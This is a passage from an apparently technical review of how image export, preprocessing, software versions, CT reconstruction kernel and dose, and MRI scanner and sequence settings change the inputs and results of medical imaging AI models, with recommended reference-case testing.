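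Exporting images from a viewer fixes the window permanently. *Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* compared a hospital's exported chest CT images with the original DICOM files. Most series with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries, had a window 400 HU wide and JPEG compression, while the normal series had windows of 480 to 530 HU and no lossy compression. A network trained on such exports could learn to recognize the export settings instead of the clots, a form of confounding by site that requires no difference between scanners.

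Radiographs can also reach the model as negatives. The lowest pixel value means white in files labeled MONOCHROME1 in the header and black in files labeled MONOCHROME2. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found that 4 of the 30 chest radiographs in a benchmark had gone to the models without the required inversion. The run still produced 297 of its 300 planned reports. The audit did not measure how much this error changed the reports. The four files were also the only ones without a recorded viewing direction, so a rule that rejected incomplete headers would have caught them.

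### Geometry, detail and normalization

Software can load a volume upside down, mirrored or with its slices in reverse order. *The LUMirage* (2025) found that changing the orientation made no significant difference to a network for aligning brain MRI scans, although the network was sensitive to preprocessing that differed from its training. A mirrored scan is more dangerous when the result has to specify left or right, because the two halves of a brain look much alike.

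Pixel spacing, the distance in millimeters between neighboring pixels, affects every measurement of size. It ranges from 0.052 to 0.326 mm in the hospital ultrasound images that Gao and colleagues used. If the software assumed the same spacing for every image, two heads of equal size could appear to differ sixfold.

Resampling an image to a new size requires interpolation, which estimates values between the original pixels. *OPTED* (2026) compared four interpolation methods on photographs of eyelids. The best, Lanczos interpolation, had roughly a third of the mean squared error of the simplest method, which copies the nearest pixel. These errors measure image fidelity and do not show whether a diagnosis would change.

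Software libraries can produce different pixels when they perform nominally the same operation. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark on everyday photographs, found that three common libraries decoded the same file differently, partly because some use a faster approximation. Changing the decoder after training lowered accuracy. Kadoury and colleagues saw that some PyTorch libraries also processed medical images differently from others, which led to inconsistent results.

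Often the resizing method matters less than using the same one in training and deployment. *OPTED* squashes eyelid images, which are about three times as wide as they are high, into squares, and cites an earlier study in which this worked better than keeping the proportions. A network trained on squashed eyelid images can recognize them, but the ultrasound network had not been trained on squashed images of heads. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification* (2025) fitted a new classifier for each image size and found only marginal differences in performance between skin images of 64, 128 and 224 pixels.

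Compression and lower bit depth both discard information. *FOSSIL* (2025) tested a classifier for mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash. Its accuracy was about 95.2% after fairly strong JPEG compression (quality 50), but 89.5% after blurring. A mammography model may tolerate compression less well, because the only visible sign of a cancer can be specks a few pixels wide. Bit depth sets the number of gray levels, which is 256 for 8 bits and 65,536 for 16. In *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection*, exporting mammograms at 8 bits lowered validation performance, and exporting them at 16 bits restored it.

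Normalization rescales the brightness of an image, often by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The result depends on which pixels the software includes. In a hypothetical brain scan, normal tissue has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a lesion has a value of 140. If the software includes only brain pixels, the lesion is 2 standard deviations above normal tissue. If it also includes an equal number of black background pixels, the standard deviation rises to 52 and the lesion is only 0.77 standard deviations above normal tissue. Different cropping, or skull stripping that leaves some background behind, can therefore change the normalized brightness of the whole brain.

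Cropping also affects how much detail remains after resizing. *DALE-CT* (2026) found that shrinking chest CT slices to 144 pixels worked better if the software first cropped them to the body.

### Why the model returns a plausible score

A neural network accepts any grid of numbers of the right size, whatever the numbers represent. Its last step usually converts a number s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which lies between 0 and 1 for every s. A chest CT with uniformly white soft tissue can therefore receive a score of 0.12, just as a correct scan can. The program stops with an error message only if a developer has written a check for that problem.

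Some programs return a normal-looking score when they fail. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system for detecting AI-generated images in which nine of the eleven known defects produced a value in the normal output range. For example, its components originally returned 0.0 when they could not decode a file, the same value they gave an image that was certainly not AI-generated. A cancer model with this defect would give an unreadable mammogram the lowest possible cancer score. These defects come from one system outside medicine, so they do not show how common such errors are in hospitals.

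### The same brain scans in different software versions

FreeSurfer is a widely used program that measures the volume and cortical thickness of brain regions on MRI. A diagnostic model that uses these measurements depends on FreeSurfer for preprocessing. *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* (Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues, 2012) compared measurements from the same 30 scans across three versions of the program, Macintosh and Hewlett-Packard computers, and two Macintosh operating systems.

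Repeating a run on the same computer with the same software gave identical results, but volumes differed by 8.8% on average and thickness by 2.8% between version 5.0.0 and the two earlier versions. About half of the regions differed significantly. Changing the computer or operating system had about half as large an effect. Individual volumes rose or fell by about 4%, but the changes almost canceled out across people and regions, so subtracting a constant would not correct them.

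Such differences can be about as large as the changes seen in a disease. An earlier study had found the parahippocampal gyrus, a region near the hippocampus, to be 14% smaller on the left and 28% smaller on the right in Alzheimer's disease. Changing the FreeSurfer version altered its volume by 13% and 11%, respectively. The researchers did not compare the results with manual outlines, so they could not tell which version was more accurate.

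*Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems* traced differences in results between operating systems to their shared software libraries and found similar problems in another brain-imaging package, FSL. Packaging the libraries with the program only partly solves this, because different builds of the program also gave different results.

Newer versions have not removed the problem. Rizzo, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Volumetric Measures Between Different Versions of FreeSurfer*, scanned 18 people twice in one session. The systematic differences between versions 5.3 and 7.4 varied more across brain regions than those between the two scans. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) found a related problem in FastSurfer, a deep-learning alternative to FreeSurfer. Retraining FastSurfer with tiny numerical changes altered its results in every cortical region more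 than similar changes altered FreeSurfer's. A retrained network therefore needs the same checks as a new software release.

### Testing with reference cases

The test starts from a written specification of the model's input. In *Robust radiomics*, Avanzo, Soda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 papers containing guidelines for studies of radiomic features. Under these guidelines, researchers should report their preprocessing steps, software version, voxel size and interpolation method. The documentation for *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* is a good example of the detail required. It records that the developers inverted images where necessary, saved them with 16 bits and deliberately left out the display window stored in the header. If a hospital applied this window, a model trained on the dataset would receive images that differ from its training images.

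The developer then supplies reference cases with their expected scores. Kadoury and colleagues ship each model with ten benchmark examinations, and each hospital must reproduce the developers' predictions before using the model. Storing the intermediate images as well makes errors easier to find, because the first image that doesn't match shows which step went wrong. The tolerances below are illustrative.

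| Stage | What to compare | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Hounsfield units of every voxel | None |
| Resampling | Image size, spacing and orientation | None |
| Resampling | Voxel values | 1 HU |
| Normalization | Model input on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Prediction | Score of each case | 0.005, with no case crossing the operating threshold |

Developers can set the real tolerances by running the cases on every computer type they support. They should compare cases one by one, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

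If an error affects 5% of a hospital's files, ten cases chosen at random have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of them. It would take 59 random cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A smaller set works if the developer deliberately includes difficult files, such as a MONOCHROME1 radiograph, a CT scan with an unusual intercept and an image with uncommon proportions. Some cases should also have scores close to the operating threshold.

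The developer's cases show that the installed software works on the developer's files, but the hospital's files may differ. The hospital should also run local examinations through the developer's original pipeline and compare the results with those from the installed software. Someone should also look at some of the final model inputs, because this can quickly reveal an inverted image, a squashed organ or a missing intensity window.

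In routine use, the pipeline should check every examination before the model runs. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends automatically checking that the software can read the pixels and that the header fields agree with one another, as well as checking spacing, slice thickness and compression. Avci and colleagues note that acquisition fields are often missing or wrong, which limits header checks. They trained a model to match MRI scans with their headers, and the match worsened as they corrupted more of the header, so comparing the header with the image can help expose a wrong entry. A simpler check for CT is to confirm that the air around the patient measures about −1000 HU.

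The pipeline should refuse an examination that fails a check and give the reason instead of a score. The software library described in highdicom's *Pixel Transforms* can raise an error if the header lacks the numbers for a required conversion. In Montreal, 15% of jobs were refused. An evaluation should count refusals, because a model tested only on accepted files may look more useful than it is.

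The hospital should repeat the reference test after every change to the model, its libraries, the operating system or the hardware, as well as monitor results in routine use. If all the cases match and the model still does worse on the new machine, the team can look for the cause in the scanner and the patients.

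## CT: reconstruction kernel, slice thickness and dose

A CT scanner can reconstruct the same raw measurements with different settings, so researchers can isolate the effect of reconstruction without scanning the same people on multiple scanners. Several groups have tested AI models this way.

### Filtered back projection and the kernel

X-rays enter the body with intensity I₀ and leave with a lower intensity I. The total attenuation along their path is p = −ln(I/I₀). The scanner measures p along many paths from many angles, and the reconstruction software uses these totals to calculate how strongly each point in the body attenuates X-rays.

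For decades the standard method was filtered back projection. Back projection alone spreads each measured total evenly along its path and adds up the results from all angles. A dense nodule appears where the paths through it cross, but with a halo, because each of those paths also brightens the tissue in front of and behind the nodule. To remove the halo, the software splits the measurements by spatial frequency f (light-dark cycles per millimeter) before back projection and multiplies each component by |f| × W(f). The factor |f| strengthens fine detail just enough to cancel the halo. The reconstruction kernel sets W(f), which determines how much of the finest detail remains.

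Noise also contains fine detail, so a sharper kernel gives a noisier image. If a kernel keeps all frequencies up to a cut-off F and removes the rest, and the noise is independent from one detector element to the next, the noise variance in the image is proportional to ∫₀^F f² df, or F³/3. Doubling F reveals details half as wide but multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √8, or about 2.8.

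Each manufacturer has its own kernels. Siemens kernels include B30f, which is soft, and B80f, which is sharp, while GE kernels include standard, lung and bone. Many sharp kernels exaggerate edges, making the rim of a dense structure brighter than it should be.

### How noise depends on dose and slice thickness

A detector that counts N photons on average has a random error of about √N, or 1/√N as a fraction of the count. Halving the dose or the slice thickness halves the number of photons that contribute to each slice. With filtered back projection and a fixed kernel, therefore:

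noise ∝ 1 / √(dose × slice thickness)

Halving the dose increases image noise by 41%, and cutting it to a quarter doubles the noise. Reducing slice thickness by the same factor has the same effect. *Convolution kernel and iterative reconstruction affect the diagnostic performance of radiomics* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used a GE scanner set to a noise level of 12 HU for 5 mm slices, which corresponded to 24 HU in the 1.25 mm slices analyzed.

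*Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* (Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports chest phantom measurements that fit well with the rule that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of dose. Lowering the tube voltage from 120 to 80 kV at the same current reduced the scanner's dose index from 5.1 to 1.2 mGy. The rule predicts 2.1 times as much noise, and the noise in an artificial nodule rose from 172 to 350 HU, which is 2.0 times as high. The rule can be less accurate in patients. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility*, scanned 94 people at average doses of 5.43 and 0.86 mSv. The rule predicts 2.5 times as much noise at the lower dose, but the noise in the air of the trachea was only 1.6 times as high.

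### How noise can look like emphysema

Emphysema destroys lung tissue and leaves air in its place, so software often measures it as the percentage of lung voxels below −950 HU. In an illustrative example, a lung without emphysema has a true density of −880 HU everywhere, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 HU. A voxel falls below the cutoff only if noise lowers it by more than 70 HU, or 2.33 standard deviations, which happens in 1% of voxels.

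At a quarter of the dose, or with 1.25 mm slices instead of 5 mm, the standard deviation is 60 HU. The emphysema cutoff is then only 1.17 standard deviations from the mean, so the software reports 12% emphysema in the same lung. A kernel with a 59% higher cut-off frequency would have the same effect.

Noise has the opposite effect on badly damaged tissue, so subtracting 11 percentage points from every noisy scan would not correct the error. If the true density is −970 HU, the measured share falls from 75% to 63% when the noise doubles. A low-dose scan can therefore overestimate emphysema in a healthy lung and underestimate it in a diseased one.

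### Iterative and deep learning reconstruction

Newer reconstruction methods reduce noise without raising the dose. In *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) describes how model-based iterative reconstruction starts from a provisional image, simulates the measurements that this image would produce and compares them with the real ones. It then adjusts the image repeatedly to minimize a sum such as

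Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² + βR

Here pᵢ is a real measurement, p̂ᵢ is the simulated one, and the weight wᵢ is small for measurements with few photons, which are unreliable. R penalizes roughness but usually spares edges, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Hybrid iterative methods use simpler models and take less time. Deep learning reconstruction uses a neural network trained on examples to turn noisy data into a cleaner image.

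Iterative and deep learning reconstruction change the texture of the noise as well as its amount. An algorithm that smooths flat areas but protects edges removes fine grain and can leave broader blotches, so two images with the same noise standard deviation can have different textures. Deep learning reconstruction often looks more natural than strong iterative reconstruction, but Qurashi warns that at very low doses or strong settings it can erase subtle findings or create structures that do not exist.

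The noise rule does not apply to hybrid iterative or deep learning reconstruction, so a smooth image does not prove that the dose was adequate. When Tsuchiya's team reduced the tube current at 120 kV from 160 to 10 mA, noise in the nodule rose 3.4-fold with filtered back projection, but only 23% with hybrid iterative reconstruction and 36% with deep learning.

### Tube voltage, contrast agent and photon-counting detectors

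Bone and contrast agent look brighter at 80 kV than at 120 kV, because calcium and iodine absorb low-energy X-rays especially strongly. A model that uses a fixed brightness threshold can therefore give different results at the two voltages, even if the noise is the same.

Contrast agents contain iodine, which brightens the arteries first, then the liver and most other organs. Its distribution changes within seconds of the injection, so a scan taken too early may not show the tumor enhancement that a model was trained to recognize. However, contrast agent doesn't always explain a model's poor performance. Sybil, a neural network that predicts lung cancer risk from one CT scan, was trained on scans without contrast agent. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* tested it on a hospital cohort in which 167 patients had contrast-enhanced scans. The AUC for one-year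 risk was 0.666 overall and 0.678 among the 121 patients with only non-contrast scans, so contrast agent probably explains little of the weak result.

The detector may also differ. Conventional detectors convert X-rays to light and record the total energy that arrives. As *Understanding Photon-Counting CT* explains, photon-counting detectors turn each photon into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the photon's energy. They can reject the small pulses caused by electronic noise and sort the rest by energy. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* gives their resolution as up to 0.11 mm within a slice and 0.2 mm between slices.

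Using a photon-counting scanner's full resolution makes images noisier. In the stent phantom of *In-Stent Restenosis in Peripheral Arterial Disease*, the contrast-to-noise ratio on one of these scanners was 6.1 with 0.2 mm slices and 11.5 with 1.0 mm slices, a 1.9-fold difference compared with the 2.2-fold difference predicted by the noise rule. There is less evidence about how well diagnostic models perform on images from these scanners. *Comparison of quantitative lung measures* (AlArab, McIntosh and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation of a CZT-based photon-counting detector CT prototype* (Mei, Roshkovan and colleagues, 2026) compared photon-counting with conventional scanners at matched doses, but both used phantoms and looked at measurements instead of diagnoses.

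### Which radiomic features remain stable

Many studies of radiomic features use the concordance correlation coefficient to compare values x and y from two settings:

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / [variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean x − mean y)²]

It equals 1 only if every pair of values is identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one setting adds a constant to every value.

Refaee, Salahuddin and colleagues (2022), in *CT Reconstruction Kernels and the Effect of Pre- and Post-Processing*, analyzed 28 scans of the Credence Cartridge phantom from five scanner models. Within each model, only the kernel varied. Of 91 features, six had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) above 0.9 for every pair of kernels, all of them measures of overall brightness, such as the mean and median. The number of features that agreed depended heavily on which kernels were compared. On two Siemens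 scanners, all 91 agreed between the sharp kernels B60f and B70f, but only six agreed between the least similar kernels.

The team also tried a correction first proposed for emphysema measurements. It splits each image into frequency bands and rescales each band's contrast to match a reference scan. Combined with the statistical correction ComBat, it significantly increased the number of reproducible features for 53 of 67 kernel pairs.

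A feature also has to distinguish one tissue from another. Michallek, Genske and colleagues tested this in *Deep learning reconstruction improves radiomics feature stability and discriminative power* (2022), using a phantom printed in iodine ink from a CT slice of a patient with liver metastases. They scanned it 20 times at each of 18 doses between 0.2 and 4 mGy, reconstructed every scan in four ways, and computed 93 features in 24 regions of normal liver, metastasis core and metastasis rim. The table gives the median, across the 18 doses, of the share of features that passed each test.

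| Reconstruction | Consistent across places in the same tissue | Different between tissues | Repeatable between scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 6% | 48% | 52% |
| Hybrid iterative | 8% | 82% | 20% |
| Model-based iterative | 6% | 84% | 17% |
| Deep learning | 22% | 92% | 39% |

Filtered back projection produced the most repeatable features, but many of them did not distinguish between the tissues. Even at a very low dose of 0.4 mGy, 66% of its features were repeatable. The researchers suspect that these features reflected a noise pattern that recurred in every scan. At doses above 1 mGy, 13% of features passed all three tests with deep learning reconstruction, compared with 5% for each of the other methods. These percentages may not apply to other patients or scanners, because the phantom repeated a single slice from one patient and all scans came from one Canon scanner.

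Zhu and colleagues compared 104 features of real lung nodules in 94 patients, each of whom had a standard-dose and a low-dose scan 4.9 seconds apart on a GE scanner. Dose had almost no effect on shape and brightness features, whose average concordance correlation coefficients (CCCs) were at least 0.977 for every reconstruction method. The average CCC for texture features was 0.897 with filtered back projection and 0.914 with high-strength deep learning reconstruction.

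High-strength deep learning reconstruction can make measurements more stable across doses but less comparable with older images. In reconstructions of the same low-dose scan, texture features from deep learning and filtered back projection had an average CCC of 0.876 at high strength and 0.908 at low strength. Measurements varied most for small nodules, with an average coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) of 14% below 10 mm and 5% between 20 and 30 mm. Some of this variation comes from the nodule outlines, because the software segmented each reconstruction separately.

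*Impact of slice thickness on reproducibility of CT radiomic features* compared 2 mm and 5 mm slices of lung tumors and concluded that slice thickness was the main parameter affecting reproducibility.

### When the diagnosis changes

An unstable feature does not necessarily make a diagnosis worse, just as being able to identify a site from its images does not prove that a model will fail. Only a test of the complete model can show whether the instability affects its diagnoses.

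Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on 215 lung nodules, all imaged on one scanner. They reconstructed each scan with a bone or a standard kernel and with three strengths of iterative reconstruction. They trained a radiomics model and a neural network on each of the six versions to recognize invasive adenocarcinoma, using 171 nodules for training and the other 44 for testing. When training and test images had the same settings, the AUC ranged from 0.863 to 0.928 for radiomics, with no significant differences between versions. For the network it ranged from 0.780 to 0.911, and 2 of 15 pairwise comparisons were significant. The next table shows the results when training and test images had different kernels, without iterative reconstruction.

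| Training kernel | Test kernel | AUC, radiomics | AUC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone | Bone | 0.928 | 0.830 |
| Bone | Standard | 0.869 | 0.749 |
| Standard | Standard | 0.919 | 0.845 |
| Standard | Bone | 0.904 | 0.961 |

The researchers concluded that the network was more sensitive to the settings. But the network trained on standard-kernel images did better on bone-kernel images than on standard ones, so a mismatch is not always harmful. The test set had only 17 invasive and 27 other nodules, so an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.98. The team also copied one outline of each nodule to all six versions, which favored radiomics because the shape features could not change.

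A more recent test of a commercial product showed a much larger effect. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, ran the product on screening scans of 300 people. It had to flag any scan with a non-calcified solid or part-solid nodule of at least 30 mm³. With 1 mm slices, its sensitivity was 77.5% with a medium-soft kernel and 31.5% with a sharp one. Specificity hardly changed (87.3% and 91.0%).

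The software still found most of the important nodules with the sharp kernel (82.0%, compared with 87.4%), but it mislabeled many of them as calcified, which usually means benign. This accounted for 58 of the 76 missed scans. The sharp kernel exaggerates edges, which may have made small nodules look as bright as calcium. The radiologists who set the reference standard judged nodule type on the medium-soft images. This may favor that kernel slightly, but it can hardly explain so many calcified labels. Changing from 1 mm to 2 mm slices made no significant difference.

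Kernels also affect size measurements. In the preprint *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) tested one detection network on soft and sharp reconstructions of the same scans. The measured diameter of 155 nodules changed by only 0.27 mm on average, but for 8 of them it crossed 6 or 8 mm, the thresholds at which a common guideline changes the recommended follow-up. In a larger set, the diameter crossed a threshold for 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm and for none above 10 mm. The network's confidence did not change significantly, but the comparison included only nodules found with both kernels, so it cannot show how many the network misses with just one of them.

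Detection fails more abruptly when noise is extreme. Tsuchiya and colleagues put solid and ground-glass nodules of 3 to 12 mm in their chest phantom and ran a commercial Fujifilm detector on the scans. At the highest dose, it found 74% of the nodules with either filtered back projection or deep learning reconstruction. At the lowest dose, 0.1 mGy, it found none with filtered back projection and 66% with deep learning. Radiologists who knew where the nodules were could still see 62.5% of them in those filtered back projection images. In one such image, noise stopped the software from recognizing the lungs, so it never searched the right area.

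Kernel and slice thickness can also change a risk score. *Exploring the Impact of Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters* reconstructed the raw data of 169 low-dose scans with three kernels and two slice thicknesses, and Sybil's predictions varied across the six versions of each scan.

### Tasks that depend on shape and tasks that depend on texture

Measuring the volume of an organ or a large tumor depends mainly on shape, and the shape features in Zhu's patients barely changed with dose or reconstruction. Volume measurement is fairly robust to a change of kernel if the slices are thin enough to show the boundary. Small nodules near a size threshold need more care, because a difference of a fraction of a millimeter in measured size can change the follow-up.

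Detecting a nodule of 8 mm or more depends mainly on its contrast with the lung and tolerates a good deal of noise. Measuring emphysema or classifying a nodule as solid, ground-glass or calcified depends on density, and noise or exaggerated edges can move voxels across a density cutoff. Predicting a nodule's invasiveness from its interior depends more on texture, and the kernel, dose and reconstruction method all alter texture.

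### What to fix in the protocol and what to record

The simplest precaution is to reconstruct a separate set of images for the AI, using the kernel and slice thickness on which its developers tested it. Radiologists can keep the images they prefer. The hospital has to set this up in advance because scanners usually keep raw data for only a short time. Once the raw data are gone, the hospital can only approximate that reconstruction by converting existing images, for example with a neural network.

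No kernel suits every product. *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* notes that smooth kernels have done better in computer-aided detection. The product in Mao's study did badly with a sharp kernel. Fujifilm's detector, however, requires scans made with a lung kernel, slices under 5 mm and no contrast agent.

If a hospital cannot match the developer's settings, it should test the model on scans made with its own settings. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* offers a useful design. The researchers took the raw data of 100 screening scans, added noise to simulate 25% and 10% of the original dose, and reconstructed all three dose levels with three kernels, which gave nine versions of each scan. Reconstructing raw data is better than filtering finished images to imitate a kernel. In Soliman's study, a simulated kernel changed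 nodule diameter by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernel did, but changed fine texture far less.

| Setting | What to fix | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | One named kernel for the AI series | Full kernel name and scanner model |
| Reconstruction method | Method and strength | Method, strength and software version |
| Slices | Thickness and spacing | Both values |
| Dose | Target noise level | Dose index, tube current and measured noise |
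| Tube voltage | One value or a tested range | Voltage used |
| Contrast agent | Whether to use it, and the scan delay | Agent, amount and actual delay |
| Detector | Photon-counting mode, if any | Detector type and mode |

The DICOM header alone is not enough to identify how a CT image was reconstructed. Soliman found that its kernel field read "STANDARD" for both filtered back projection and iterative reconstructions of a phantom. Four measures of noise and sharpness computed from the pixels distinguished these reconstructions with an AUC of 0.995. A hospital should therefore store a noise measurement from a fixed place, such as the air in the trachea, with every AI result. A jump in this value may be the first sign that the reconstruction has changed when the header has not.

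## MRI: vendor, field strength and sequence settings

Ordinary MRI has no common brightness scale like CT's, on which water is 0 HU. White matter might have a brightness of 300 on one scanner and 1,100 on another, even when both are working properly. An MRI image shows only how bright each tissue is compared with the others, and even that depends on the scanner and its settings.

### How tissue and settings produce the signal

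An MRI scanner's magnet aligns a small fraction of the body's hydrogen nuclei, most of which are in water or fat. A radio pulse tips the resulting magnetization sideways, and a receiver coil detects the signal it then emits. The signal soon fades, while the magnetization returns to its original direction more slowly. Both processes happen at different speeds in different tissues, so changing the timing of the pulses and the recording changes which tissues look bright.

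A common type of sequence, the spoiled gradient echo, uses rapid pulses and destroys any leftover signal before each new one. *Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation* (2020) simulates its images with this equation:

S = G × PD × sin θ × (1 − E) / (1 − E cos θ) × exp(−TE/T2*), where E = exp(−TR/T1)

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| S | Brightness of the voxel | Everything below |
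| G | Gain, an arbitrary scaling factor | Scanner, coil, field strength |
| PD | Proton density, roughly the water content | Tissue |
| θ | Flip angle, how far each pulse tips the magnetization | Protocol |
| TR | Repetition time, from one pulse to the next | Protocol |
| TE | Echo time, from the pulse to the recorded signal | Protocol |
| T1 | Time constant of the magnetization's recovery | Tissue, field strength |
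| T2* | Time constant of the signal's decay | Tissue, field strength, evenness of the field |

Brightness has no fixed unit because it depends on the gain G. Doubling G doubles every value in the image, although the anatomy is the same. *Physics-Informed Latent Diffusion for Multimodal Brain MRI Synthesis* (2024) treats G as part of the proton density, because the signal is proportional to both.

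### Gray and white matter at 1.5 T and 3 T

Wright, Mougin and colleagues (2008), in *Water proton T1 measurements in brain tissue at 7, 3, and 1.5T*, measured T1 in four people. Between 1.5 tesla (T) and 3 T, T1 rose from 646 ms to 838 ms in white matter and from 1,197 ms to 1,607 ms in gray matter. The next table applies the equation to these values, with an illustrative repetition time of 20 ms, G and PD set to 1, and an echo time so short that T2* doesn't matter.

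| Flip angle | Field strength | White matter | Gray matter | Gray darker than white by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5 T | 0.117 | 0.091 | 22% |
| 10° | 3 T | 0.107 | 0.078 | 26% |
| 25° | 1.5 T | 0.106 | 0.064 | 39% |
| 25° | 3 T | 0.087 | 0.050 | 42% |

In this example, doubling the field strength changes the contrast by 3 or 4 percentage points, while adjusting the flip angle changes it by 16 or 17. Images from two 3 T scanners with different protocols can therefore differ more than images from a 1.5 T and a 3 T scanner with the same protocol. The real differences between gray and white matter are smaller than those in the table, because gray matter contains more water, which makes it brighter.

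Portable scanners use much weaker magnets. On a custom-built 50 mT (0.05 T) scanner, O'Reilly and Webb (2021), in *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue*, measured a T1 of 275 ms in white matter and 327 ms in gray matter. With a flip angle of 25° and the same repetition time as above, gray matter would be only 10% darker than white matter, and its higher water content could cancel that difference. T2, the decay time without the effect of an uneven field, was about 102 ms in both tissues, so a longer echo time would not help distinguish them. A low-field scanner needs its own protocol, and a model trained at 1.5 T or 3 T needs separate testing on its images.

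### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes an ideal scanner. *PSACNN* (2019) notes that such formulas do not always match how a scanner implements a sequence, so identical settings can produce different contrast. *Unified 3D MRI Representations via Sequence-Invariant Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds a term for the coil's uneven sensitivity and another for magnetization transfer, in which water exchanges magnetization with large molecules such as those in myelin.

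A receiver coil detects nearby tissue more strongly, so brightness varies smoothly across the image, an effect called a bias field. The radio pulse is uneven too, and that changes contrast as well as brightness. If a pulse meant to tip the magnetization by 10° at 3 T tips it by only 8° in one region, the difference between gray and white matter there falls from 26% to 21%. The problem grows with field strength. *New Developments and Applications of the MP2RAGE Sequence* (Marques and Gruetter, 2013) reports that it severely hampers ordinary T1-weighted imaging above 3 T.

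The scanner encodes position with magnetic gradients, which become less linear away from the center of the magnet. This distorts the anatomy near the edges of the image. Manufacturers can correct the distortion, but outside researchers may not be able to. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, skipped the correction, partly because it requires proprietary files for Siemens scanners.

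Parallel imaging shortens a scan by measuring only part of the data and using several receiver coils to reconstruct the rest. An acceleration factor of R multiplies the noise by g√R, where g is at least 1 and varies across the image. With R = 2 and g = 1.2, noise rises by 70%. The manufacturer's filters may then smooth the image, sharpen edges or interpolate to a finer grid. Deep learning reconstruction can make a short scan look as clean as a long one, but it carries the same risks as in CT.

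### The same brains on different scanners

In *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions* (2025), Seehafer, Schmill and colleagues scanned ten healthy young adults on four scanners within four hours. They measured brain volumes with mdbrain, a commercial program that also gives each volume as a percentile adjusted for age, sex and head size.

| Scanner | Mean whole-brain volume | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|
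| Philips 1.5 T | 1,215 ml | 18 |
| Philips 3 T | 1,233 ml | 31 |
| Siemens 1.5 T | 1,313 ml | 65 |
| Siemens 3 T | 1,302 ml | 60 |

Brain volumes measured on the two 1.5 T scanners differed by 98 ml, or about 8%. People with multiple sclerosis lose roughly 0.5% to 1% of their brain volume a year, so a patient who moved from the Siemens to the Philips scanner could appear to have lost at least seven years' worth of tissue. Moving from the Philips to the Siemens could hide a real loss.

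For whole-brain volume, the scanner's manufacturer mattered more than its field strength. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.99 between the two scanners from each manufacturer, but between manufacturers it was 0.76 at 1.5 T and 0.87 at 3 T. For white matter volume, however, the two 3 T scanners agreed more closely (ICC 0.99) than the two Siemens scanners did (0.81). Changing the head coil on the Siemens 3 T scanner hardly affected the volumes. Ventricle volumes were also stable, probably because fluid contrasts strongly with brain tissue.

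These results do not isolate the effect of the hardware, because the team used the hospital's routine protocols, which were more alike within a manufacturer than between manufacturers. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* (Alelyani, Gameraddin and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.5 T with 3 T on systems that also differed in vendor and sequence, so it cannot isolate the effect of field strength either.

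Agreement on whole-brain measurements across all four scanners was lower for percentiles (ICC 0.49) than for volumes (ICC 0.87). A likely reason is that adjusting for head size removes much of the real variation between people but none of the variation between scanners.

The choice of software can affect brain volume measurements more than the choice of scanner. Bürkle, Nazzal and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions*, scanned 12 people twice on each of six Siemens scanners and measured the images with seven programs. One program, AssemblyNet, measured 10 to 15 ml (2% to 3%) more white matter on the three 1.5 T scanners than on the reference 3 T scanner. On the reference scanner, FastSurfer measured 74 ml more white matter than AssemblyNet. Because the study used only Siemens scanners, it probably understates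 the effect of changing scanners in a hospital with several makes. The team had a link to AIRAmed, which makes one of the tested programs.

Small structures vary at least as much relative to their size. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev, 2025) ran FastSurfer on 15 scans of one traveling subject. The left hippocampus measured between 4.42 and 4.44 cm³ on five consecutive days on the same scanner, but between 4.16 and 4.53 cm³ on other scanners, a range of about 8%. The paper questions whether such measurements can reveal changes of 5% to 10% in small regions.

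The evidence on diagnosis is weaker. Avci and colleagues found no significant benefit from their anatomical maps when an Alzheimer's classifier trained on Siemens scans was tested on GE scans. But the maps significantly improved accuracy, by about 12%, when the training and test scans came from the same manufacturer. They may therefore mainly make the disease easier to recognize and do little to offset differences between manufacturers.

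### When lesion size matters more than the scanner

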